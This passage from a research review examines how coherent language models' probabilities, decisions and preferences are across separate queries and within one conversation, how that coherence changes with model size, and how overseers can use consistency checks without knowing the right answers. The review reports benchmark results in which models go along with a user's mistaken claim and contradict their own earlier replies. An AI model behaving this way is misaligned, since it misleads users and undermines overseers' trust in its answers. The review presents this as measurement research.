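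A more demanding version tests predictions about kinds of decision, or whole domains, left out of the fit. These predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but were significantly worse than before for weaker ones, so an observer would have to learn a weaker model's habits separately in each setting. The strongest models are also easier to question, because their answer to the one prompt that asks for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

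Part of the gap between weak and strong models may be due to chance. Answers were sampled at temperature 1, and a model whose answers vary a lot is hard to predict even if its average answers are orderly, so the index mixes random variation between samples with systematic difference. Smolin and Wilder also dropped every case in which a model didn't give all 16 answers in a readable form. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the strongest models, so the models weren't always compared on the same cases.

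### Predictable but inconsistent

Twelve of the 13 decisions test for systematic differences more directly, because they present the same four choices in three ways. For example, the model may be told to act if the probability is at least 20%, told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains four points if the event is real and loses one if it isn't. These are the same decision for a model that maximizes its expected payoff. The four choices use ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% by the same formula that gave 9% for the student at risk of dropping out.

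Smolin and Wilder compare these thresholds with the models' fitted tipping points. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B often had different tipping points for equivalent decisions, and weaker models tended to require a higher probability before betting. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be ordinary risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined this way, had the tipping points closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little effect of framing.

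A model with strong framing effects can still be predictable. Suppose it screens patients whenever $z$ is above 0.2 but takes the equivalent bet only when $z$ is above 0.4. When $z = 0.3$, it screens the patient but refuses the bet, and these choices can't both maximize the expected payoff. Yet an observer who has learned the two tipping points will predict both choices correctly. The main test allows this because each prompt has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models do have degrees of belief but don't reliably convert them into the probabilities and decisions that a prompt calls for.

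The same is true of probabilities. A model could always state $z$ for an event and $1.23 - z$ for its complement. One hidden number would then predict both answers without error, but a bettor would still make 0.115 per unit staked in every case. The experiment could not detect this kind of fault in any model, because only one of the 16 prompts calls for a numerical probability, so there is no second number to add to it.

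Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that such faults are unavoidable because a system that predicts the next word must give incoherent probabilities, which a bettor can exploit. This need not conflict with the view he shares with Lederman that instances have beliefs, because a belief only has to predict behavior well enough. His argument also doesn't establish how large the incoherence is. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, the arbitrage profit varied a hundredfold between models, which matters a lot in practice even if the profit never reaches zero for any model.

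The problems are also easier to describe with a single number, because each has only two possible outcomes and one probability captures the whole belief about them. The stock forecasts had four possible ranges, which take three numbers to describe, and many of the contradictions in them came from combining ranges. With two outcomes there are no ranges to combine, and none of the 16 prompts involves two events at once, as Jhang's example of the truck driver who watches birds did. Smolin and Wilder themselves call for tests beyond one-off decisions of this kind. GPT-OSS-120B was close to coherent about stocks but far from it about people, so success with patients and werewolves may not extend to other subjects either.

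### Many answers from one line of reasoning

The results so far concern the model, because every prompt started a new context and answers in some contexts predicted answers in others. To compare the model with the instance, Smolin and Wilder used the branching experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model gives five estimates after each of five passages of reasoning about a case. Estimates that follow the same passage come from instances with the same history up to that point, whereas estimates that follow different passages share only the weights and the original case.

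About half of the variance within a case is associated with the passage, a share called the intraclass correlation (ICC). The researchers take its size as a reason to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's, because an instance that has reasoned its way toward one view tends to keep it.

Even with an ICC of 0.5, estimates still vary a lot within one line of reasoning. If the choice of reasoning passage and the final answer each add variation with a standard deviation of 0.05, two estimates typically differ by 10 percentage points after different passages and by about 7 after the same passage, a reduction of less than a third.

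The ICC also leaves out the differences between cases. Suppose the average estimate varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance between patients is then 0.04, compared with 0.005 for the passage and the final answer together, so 89% of the total variance is between patients. Half of the variation within each case could therefore belong to the instance while the weights and the patient's profile still determine most of what an observer wants to predict.

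A second branching experiment supports this picture. Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages for each case and put all 16 prompts after each one. They then used judgments of likelihood to predict decisions, and decisions to predict judgments, comparing answers that followed the same passage with answers that followed different ones. Answers that followed a different passage usually still predicted a good deal, but answers that followed the same passage generally did better, sometimes much better. An overseer who wants to know what a model will decide after a particular piece of reasoning should therefore ask it in that context, though asking in a fresh context is still useful.

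Branches can agree about the patient without sharing a stored opinion. Each branch begins with the same profile, and the same weights tend to produce a similar judgment from it, much as a calculator gives the same sum twice without storing the first result. This is no objection to Goldstein and Lederman's view, on which successful prediction is what matters. But it does mean that evidence from another branch does not count against Birch, who doubts the continuity, not the predictability.

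Within a branch, it is hard to tell whether later answers reflect a belief or just follow an earlier sentence. The prompt asks how likely it is that the patient has the disease, so a passage may well end with a phrase like "fairly unlikely". If later answers follow that phrase, this would be a form of self-commitment. Smolin and Wilder avoided asking for a number for this reason, but a verdict in words can have a similar effect. Shuffling or removing the last sentence of each passage would show how much of the ICC depends on it.

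They branched only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, not the GPT-5.6 models. The strongest models might reach the same conclusion whichever passage they sample, which would leave little reason to treat their instances separately. Or their reasoning might affect their conclusions more, since they can do more with it.

The branches pose a harder problem for the model-persona view than the two users with incompatible news. Beckmann and Butlin explain contradictory beliefs in one persona by its different experiences, but every branch received the same evidence. They would have to count a randomly sampled passage of the model's own reasoning as an experience, or accept that one mind disagrees with itself by chance. Smolin and Wilder mention personas as possible holders of belief but did not vary them. A tester could use their method to do so, by putting the 16 prompts to the same model in several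 personas and checking whether answers given in one persona predict answers in another as well as they predict other answers in the same persona.

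## How each form changes with model size and capability

Whether coherence increases with model size or capability depends on which relation between answers researchers test, and often on how the scoring treats a model that knows little or avoids taking a position. Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' answers across contexts far better than the weakest models', which suggests that models might become more coherent as they improve. Other researchers who compared larger and smaller models found trends in both directions.

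"Larger" can also mean different things. With open models, researchers can compare the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI and its main competitors rarely publish this number, so studies of commercial models compare successive releases or product tiers, which differ in training as well as size.

### Number sequences and rewordings

In 2023, Bartsch and colleagues measured across-context coherence in three OpenAI models, using the ambiguous number sequences described earlier and a temperature of 0. Each model's continuation of a sequence in one context matched the rule it gave in another 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. If the models had found valid answers just as often but chosen among them at random, the rates would have been 8.5%, 10% and 15%.

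Part of the rise in consistency comes from better arithmetic. A rule given in one context and a number given in another count as consistent only if the rule also generates the numbers in the question, so a model that can't find a fitting rule fails regardless of the number it gave. On sequences with a single valid rule, text-davinci-003 found it 31% of the time and GPT-4 59%. When Bartsch and colleagues made the task harder for the same models by writing the numbers in base 2, consistency still correlated very strongly with finding correct rules.

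Testing at temperature 0 also favors the models. Text-davinci-003, the only one of the three whose token probabilities the researchers could read, almost always ranked the valid continuations it had not chosen above every invalid one. With random sampling, it would sometimes have produced one of these valid alternatives, which would presumably have lowered the match rate.

The researchers then showed each model its own rule and its own continuation and asked whether the two were consistent. The two older models answered yes too often, while GPT-4 answered no far too often. GPT-4's separate answers agreed most often, but it was the worst at recognizing that agreement when both answers were in its context.

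In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested how consistently six sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, answered paraphrased questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the grade on the original wording (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the most common grade across all wordings. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics benchmarks, and the other two test factual knowledge.

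| Qwen3 size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.7 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 |
| 1.7B | 11.4 | 11.9 | 23.1 | 21.8 |
| 4B | 5.7 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| 8B | 4.8 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| 32B | 4.1 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

The larger models are clearly more stable on three of the four benchmarks, but a model that is nearly always right can rarely switch between right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, the smallest model answered 62.7% of the questions correctly and the largest 94.2%. Two unrelated answers would differ in correctness 47% of the time at the lower accuracy (2 × 0.627 × 0.373) and 11% of the time at the higher one, a drop by a factor of about 4.3. The measured rate fell by the same factor, from 17.7% to 4.1%. The extra stability on this benchmark is therefore roughly what we would expect from the extra accuracy.

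SimpleQA shows the same dependence at low accuracy. The 0.6B model got none of its questions right, so its grade could only switch between "wrong" and "not attempted", and it has the lowest rate in the column. GPT-4.1 mini's grade switched on 6.9% of these questions and the larger GPT-4.1's on 13.9%, possibly because GPT-4.1 mini answered less than half as many correctly.

### When larger models satisfy a rule less often

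Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that larger models did worse on two logical rules. They tested base models, which have not yet had instruction tuning, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "A golden retriever is a", rather than a question, and used the probabilities of possible next words to estimate how likely the model was to treat each word as an acceptable continuation.

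Anything that is a dog is also a mammal. So if "dog" is acceptable in that sentence, "mammal" should be too. Call the two estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The model breaks the rule only when it accepts "dog" and rejects "mammal", so if the two judgments are independent, the probability that it satisfies the rule is

$$1 - p_1(1 - p_2)$$

A coin flip for each word would give 0.75, and a model passes an item if it scores higher. Transitivity works the same way but adds a premise. For example, if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal. For negation, a word should be acceptable after exactly one of "is a" and "is not a". The table gives the percentage of items that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

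| Family | Implication | Transitivity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 12B | 79.7 → 45.2 | 81.0 → 40.4 | 18.5 → 19.2 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 68.7 → 50.0 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 82.8 → 64.1 | 76.4 → 56.4 | 17.2 → 20.9 |

The drops are large and occur in all three families, but they are easy to misread because a model that has learned more has more chances to break the rule. A model that hasn't learned what a golden retriever is can pass with $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, which gives 0.82. A model that has learned it is a dog, with $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, gets 0.64 and fails.

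Richardson and colleagues traced the decline to a shift toward the more specific word. On average, the broader word's estimate was 0.17 higher than the specific word's in the smallest Gemma model and 0.24 lower in the largest. The shift may reflect how people write more than what the models have learned about mammals, because people seldom complete that sentence with "mammal". Both words also fill the same blank, so probability that goes to "dog" isn't available for "mammal". Richardson and colleagues correct for this by raising the estimates when many continuations are plausible, but the correction is smaller for a model that concentrates its probability on fewer words. They caution against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners.

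Neither estimate can be based on the other, so this result belongs with the across-context results, even though both words in an implication item continue the same text. Someone who reads probabilities off a base model shouldn't expect them to satisfy implication better in larger models.

A falling contradiction rate can be just as misleading. *Coherence Under Commitment* describes a case in Qwen2.5, an older family of Alibaba models. The test uses 204 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a possible conclusion. The model is asked in separate queries whether the premises imply the conclusion and whether they imply its negation. If the two probabilities of "yes" add up to more than 1, the excess counts as a contradiction.

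| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over 1 | 0.166 | 0.025 |
| Average sum of the two "yes" probabilities | 0.674 | 0.115 |
| Problems with a definite verdict | 30.9% | 7.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 40.2% | 38.2% |

The larger model looks almost seven times as coherent because it answered "no" to both questions nearly every time. Those answers are correct only when the premises leave the matter open, as they did in 62 of the 204 problems. The 3B model gave no definite verdict on more than 90% of the problems, regardless of whether the conclusion was true, false or open. Llama models showed a milder version of the same pattern between 1B and 8B, with fewer contradictions, fewer definite verdicts and slightly lower accuracy.

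All of these models are small, and these results don't imply that frontier models owe their coherence to hedging. By contrast, in the stock forecasts discussed earlier, arbitrage profit varied a hundredfold between models, and a forecaster can't avoid arbitrage losses by giving everything a low probability. If four ranges of returns cover every possibility and each gets a probability of 0.1, a bettor can buy bets on all four for 0.4 and collect 1.

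### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They gave models many forced choices between two outcomes, such as a human being happy for ten minutes and an alligator being saved from death. They sampled the choices independently, so this too measures coherence across contexts. They then tried to fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The fit is poor if a model often chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

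"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that larger models chose more decisively between options and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. This matters for safety because a system with coherent values of its own might act on them in situations its developers never tested.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to choices a model has already made. The harder test is whether the model's values carry over to new choices. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

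The test uses 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, each expanded into a "ladder" of seven versions: the original, three worse versions and three better ones. The happiness ladder runs from "a faint flicker of contentment" to a happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. The model chooses between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed in half of the trials. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and alternative. The curve passes only if the win rate never falls from one version to the next better one.

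When shown two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. *Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, MINT, shows GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, choosing between the happiness ladder and the alligator. The model's preference for human happiness dropped at two points where the happiness became more intense.

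Size did not reliably help. The table gives pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best in both columns, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than size. That holds for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained only four points from reasoning, and GLM-4.5 lost nine. The subject of the ladder made a bigger difference than reasoning or size. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders about lives and species and 39% for those about personal freedom.

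The ranking of models is less certain than the finding that all of them fail often. A flat curve passes, so a model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human, passes that comparison. This seems to have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of its curves. GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning, the worst of the instruction-tuned models, showed one in 86%. Opus also wrote the ladders, though it was no better than GPT-5.4 at picking the better of two versions. Ignoring the difference between versions makes the test easier, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since ten minutes of any happiness may be worth less than a life.

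I don't think the two studies conflict as much as their conclusions suggest.

Ajayi and colleagues fitted each curve with the closest curve that never falls, which accounted for about 93% of the variation on average. A model can therefore have preferences that a utility function describes well and still reverse itself somewhere on a large share of the ladders.

### Evidence and earlier replies in one context

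Fewer researchers have compared coherence within a single context across model sizes. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use evidence given in the context. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence should multiply the odds of one possibility over another by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second.

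In one example, a short text about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and the researchers read off the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". They add the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and read them off again. Finally, they measure how probable the model finds that sentence when the text has already named Austen, and when it has named Shakespeare. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the expected and observed changes are

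$$\Delta_{\text{exp}} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{obs}} = \ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

When a perfect Bayesian sees new evidence, its beliefs change by exactly the amount Bayes' theorem predicts. Imran and colleagues computed the correlation between the actual and predicted changes across 6,460 combinations and called it the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In base models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen2.5. It rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size ($r = 0.906$). Newer families tend to be both larger and better trained, which could inflate that figure, but the coefficient also rose with size within each family, except between one pair of GPT-2 models.

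Updates can be too small even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3.1 8B, the observed change was typically about 0.46 times the expected one. Suppose a sentence is nine times as probable under Austen as under Shakespeare, and the two authors start equally likely. Austen's probability should rise to 90%, but an update of this size raises it to only about 73%. Every model the researchers tested updated too little. Llama 3.1 8B also updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, only slightly less often than a Llama model one sixth its size.

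Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at Bayesian consistency, though it did better on other rules. Their choice of measure may explain the lack of improvement. They measured the size of the errors instead of a correlation, and Imran and colleagues suspect that this penalizes models that give more confident predictions.

Each of these probabilities comes from a separate instance, so the study doesn't measure within-context coherence in the strict sense. It tests whether one set of beliefs could explain the model's answers across contexts that contain different evidence. This is indirectly relevant to a single conversation, because a model that uses its context poorly will also have trouble staying consistent with what it has already written there.

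*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models stay consistent with their earlier replies, which the paper calls self-coherence. Fifty of its 273 test conversations concern this. In one, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says that, now the Wi-Fi works, all that's left is to choose a book. A coherent reply would point out that the device still needs to be registered, but most of the leading models agreed with the user.

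Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 45%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed about 14% of the time. Among open models, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 20%. Qwen2.5 scored 12% at 14B and 16% at 72B, a difference of two conversations out of 50.

These scores don't measure how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use. The test includes only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed, so scores were bound to be low. The earlier replies usually came from another model, and the user always pushed toward the contradiction, so the test largely measures sycophancy. The models also date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The results still hint that larger models hold on to earlier replies somewhat better when a user is mistaken. Armstrong's planted answers add little evidence for this, because apart from one very small model, the strength of self-commitment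 showed no clear relation to size.

### The share of error that is random

A much-discussed study from early 2026 appears to show capable models becoming less coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how advanced AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might behave erratically and pursue no goal at all. To tell these apart, they put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

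$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are all random.

Take a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Together they make $1-p$, so

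$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence is just the model's accuracy. A model that is right half the time scores 0.5, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9. Yet two answers from the first model disagree 50% of the time, and two from the second only 18%. The second model contradicts itself less and counts as more incoherent. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a different error measure, based on the probabilities a model gives to each option, but they report similar results with squared error.)

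Over many questions, error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise or fall as models grow. It falls if a larger model stops making random slips and keeps only the mistakes it makes every time, and rises if the model starts to sometimes answer correctly questions that the smaller one always got wrong. Both seem to happen. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In small networks trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

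The results on length are more consistent. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions get longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, dividing them into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. If the total error was also about the same, the answers in that half must have varied more. So a model that happens to reason at length is probably more likely to reach a different conclusion in another session.

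Critics objected to the name "incoherence" because the measure rates a model with tiny random errors as highly incoherent and a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything as perfectly coherent. They also thought the researchers had overstated the effect of size, since in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. And they saw little reason to extrapolate from multiple-choice tests to the goals of a superintelligent system.

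The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that the team had not studied "in-context error consistency", which is whether the errors within one transcript are consistent with each other. In the revised text, they use "error-incoherence" and say that the effect of model size depends on the experiment. Hägele and colleagues still maintain that scale alone is unlikely to remove random errors, and that the effect of length is their most robust finding.

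Error-incoherence is the variance in a model's answers divided by its total error. It isn't a form of coherence in either sense used here, because it never compares answers to different questions. A model that gave Gemini's two contradictory Taiwan forecasts every time would have no variance in its answers, and so an error-incoherence of zero. The measure also doesn't cover agreement within a conversation, since every sample comes from its own context. The variance alone is informative about separate contexts, because it corresponds to sampling disagreement. The ratio instead describes what kind of mistakes a model makes, and computing it requires the right answers, which an overseer doesn't have.

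### Comparing the two trends

The evidence so far can't show whether one form of coherence improves faster than the other, because researchers have mostly measured the two with different tests. For example, a rise from 67% to 82% on number sequences can't be compared with a rise from 6% to 20% on conversations with a mistaken user, because the two tests use different units and differ in difficulty.

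Coherence across contexts can rise or fall with model size, depending on which relation is tested. Between 0.6B and 14B, Qwen3 models became about twice as stable under rewording on TruthfulQA, but the share of items on which they satisfied the implication rule fell from 83% to 64%. The implication test used base models.

A few of the studies described earlier measured both forms on the same models. Jhang found a much wider gap between separate and joint estimates in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B than in newer commercial models. That would fit the idea that weaker models are already coherent within one context and stronger ones also become more coherent across contexts. But GPT-OSS-120B had a slightly wider gap than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

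Yamin and colleagues' results also suggest that coherence within a context can develop before coherence across contexts. Three of their larger models nearly always acted on their stated probabilities, but those probabilities still shifted between contexts. However, all six of their models are small, and the two measures again differ in kind, since one is a share of decisions and the other is a distance between probabilities.

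A proper test would use a single family of models in many sizes, all trained the same way. The experimenter would write sets of linked questions with known answers, then ask every model the questions in each set both in separate fresh contexts and one after another in a single chat that keeps the model's own answers. The experimenter would score both arrangements by the same rule and repeat each many times to distinguish disagreement caused by random sampling from systematic differences.

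Several of the problems above call for extra controls. The experimenter should report accuracy and how often the model takes a definite position, so that hedging isn't mistaken for coherence. A third condition, with unrelated questions and answers filling the chat, would show how much of any difference comes from longer text rather than from the linked answers. The questions also need to be hard enough that small models still contradict themselves within one chat, or that score will have no room to improve.

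The experimenter would also have to decide in advance what counts as a different rate of improvement. Suppose contradictions fall from 60% to 30% in separate contexts and from 10% to 5% in a single chat. Both have halved, so the two forms improved equally in relative terms, but the gap between them has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25.

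## Oversight that compares answers from separate queries

An experiment like that needs questions with known answers, which an overseer doesn't have. Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for people in this position. With $P$ for the relation among the questions and $Q$ for the relation that must then hold among the answers, a model $f$ is consistent if, for every set of questions,

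$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

A failure proves an error, but the value of a pass depends on how closely coherence and accuracy go together in practice.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines already play better than any human, which makes them a natural first test. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (the player to move should lose) to 1 (that player should win). Without pawns or castling, the rules of chess are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings of each one in different orientations. The largest difference was above 0.05 for 20.2% of positions, above 0.25 for 0.6%, and above 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a separate check on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning,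 then 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

The engine ran without randomness, so all these differences are systematic. Large differences are rare, but a random search underestimates how many exist. An algorithm that evolves positions toward bigger failures raised the share with a difference above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%. Strengthening the engine with eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

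For forecasts, they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on four rules. Under one of these, negation, the chance that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the chance that they won't must add up to 1. A violation is "strong" if the sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2, so Gemini's forecasts about Taiwan, which were off by 0.23, would just qualify. The table gives the percentage of strong violations.

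| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Same forecast for paraphrases | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Steady change over time | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The rates aren't comparable between rules, because a violation of 0.2 means something different for each. The rule about time covers quantities that can't fall, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. The models forecast the quantity for five different years, and the violation is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years. If just two neighbouring forecasts are in the wrong order, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the violation is 0.05, so a strong violation takes much more disorder than that.

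Most of this comes from systematic differences between separate contexts rather than from chance. The researchers took the median of several answers to each question, and when they asked identical questions four times, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

They also tried a prompt that told the model to write out the opposite question and answer both, which brings within-context coherence into each separate session. This reduced GPT-4's strong violations of the negation rule, which the prompt was meant to address, from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, a change they don't consider significant. An overseer who checked only negation would have found few violations, even though the model was still provably wrong on most of the Bayes questions.

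The bail test used the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each record, Fluri and colleagues created ten altered versions that were clearly better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. A worse record should never turn a refusal of bail into an approval. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 Turbo broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%.

They attribute the low rate to the simplicity of the records, which lets a model apply a simple and mostly consistent rule. That rule may still be bad. A model that refused bail to everybody would pass every time, so the lack of a consistency violation for 95% of suspects doesn't show whether the decisions were legally right. The results also depend on which alterations are tested. In a related test, a small legal model decided whether a case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its decision, but paraphrasing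 the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation.

### Linked forecasting questions

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the forecasting test and extended it to ten rules. They took some starting questions from forecasting sites and had a model write others from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the linked questions. Some rules need only one starting question, which GPT-4o negates or paraphrases. Others need two, which it combines to ask, for example, whether both events will happen or whether the second will happen if the first does.

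Random combinations of questions can be absurd, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production rises. A model therefore rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecaster then received each question in a separate query.

To score the answers, they imagine a market that uses the forecasts as prices. A trader can move a price, and earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one for whatever outcome occurs. Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its complement $n$, and the trader moves these to $q$ and $1-q$. The trader earns

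$$2\ln q - \ln p - \ln(1-n)$$

if the event happens, and

$$2\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-p) - \ln n$$

if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is highest when $q$ makes the two equal, which gives

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}\right)$$

If a model answers 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its complement, $V$ is about 0.01, the threshold at which a set of forecasts fails. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 away from 1, but their $V$ is 0.057 because the first answer implies an 11% chance of the complement, eleven times the 1% given by the second. Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit is linear and would be 0.05 for both pairs. For Gemini's Taiwan forecasts, $V$ is 0.079.

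The score grows smoothly, so small random differences between queries add little to it. But the score doesn't separate differences caused by sampling from systematic ones, so a forecaster whose answers vary a lot from run to run would also score badly.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason, failed by exceeding the threshold on 58% of negation pairs made from forecasting-site questions.

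The starting questions had already resolved, so Paleka and colleagues could compare coherence with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. Their forecasters used eight models, with and without written reasoning, and they excluded any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% every time. The table shows correlations across forecasters between the average violation and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

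| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| One event, then another given the first | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check that best predicts accuracy requires that the chance of one event, times the chance of a second event given the first, equals the chance of both. If a bill has a 50% chance of passing, and a 20% chance of being struck down in court if it passes, the chance that both happen must be 10%. Few forecasters will satisfy this by accident, whereas a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. On news questions, forecasters with more coherent negations were, if anything, less accurate, though a correlation of −0.36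 among so few forecasters could be due to chance.

Part of the overall correlation exists because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for coherence. An alternative violation score correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. It measures how far, in standard deviations, the forecasts are from those of a forecaster who samples possible worlds and reports how often each event occurs. Andrews and Sarkar's rank correlation on stock returns is higher still, at 0.91, but it also compares models with one another.

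The choice of accuracy measure could also affect these correlations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the Brier score gives little weight to rare events. If events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% has an average score of 0.0475, so perfect foresight can improve the score by no more than that. But trading profit is most sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. A forecaster can therefore be very incoherent about rare events and have only a slightly worse Brier score.

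### Repairing the contradictions

If incoherent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster coherent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system built on GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, it generates linked questions, asks the model each one in a separate query, and replaces the original forecast with the trader's price $q$. For Gemini's 35% and 88%, that price would be about 21%.

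The system became more coherent on the rules it used for repair, especially negation. This gain wasn't guaranteed, because each linked question is repaired using linked questions of its own. Suppose the model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging each answer with the next gives 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the paraphrase, which still differ by 0.1. Repeating the repair several times reduced such gaps further. But accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did coherence on the other rules.

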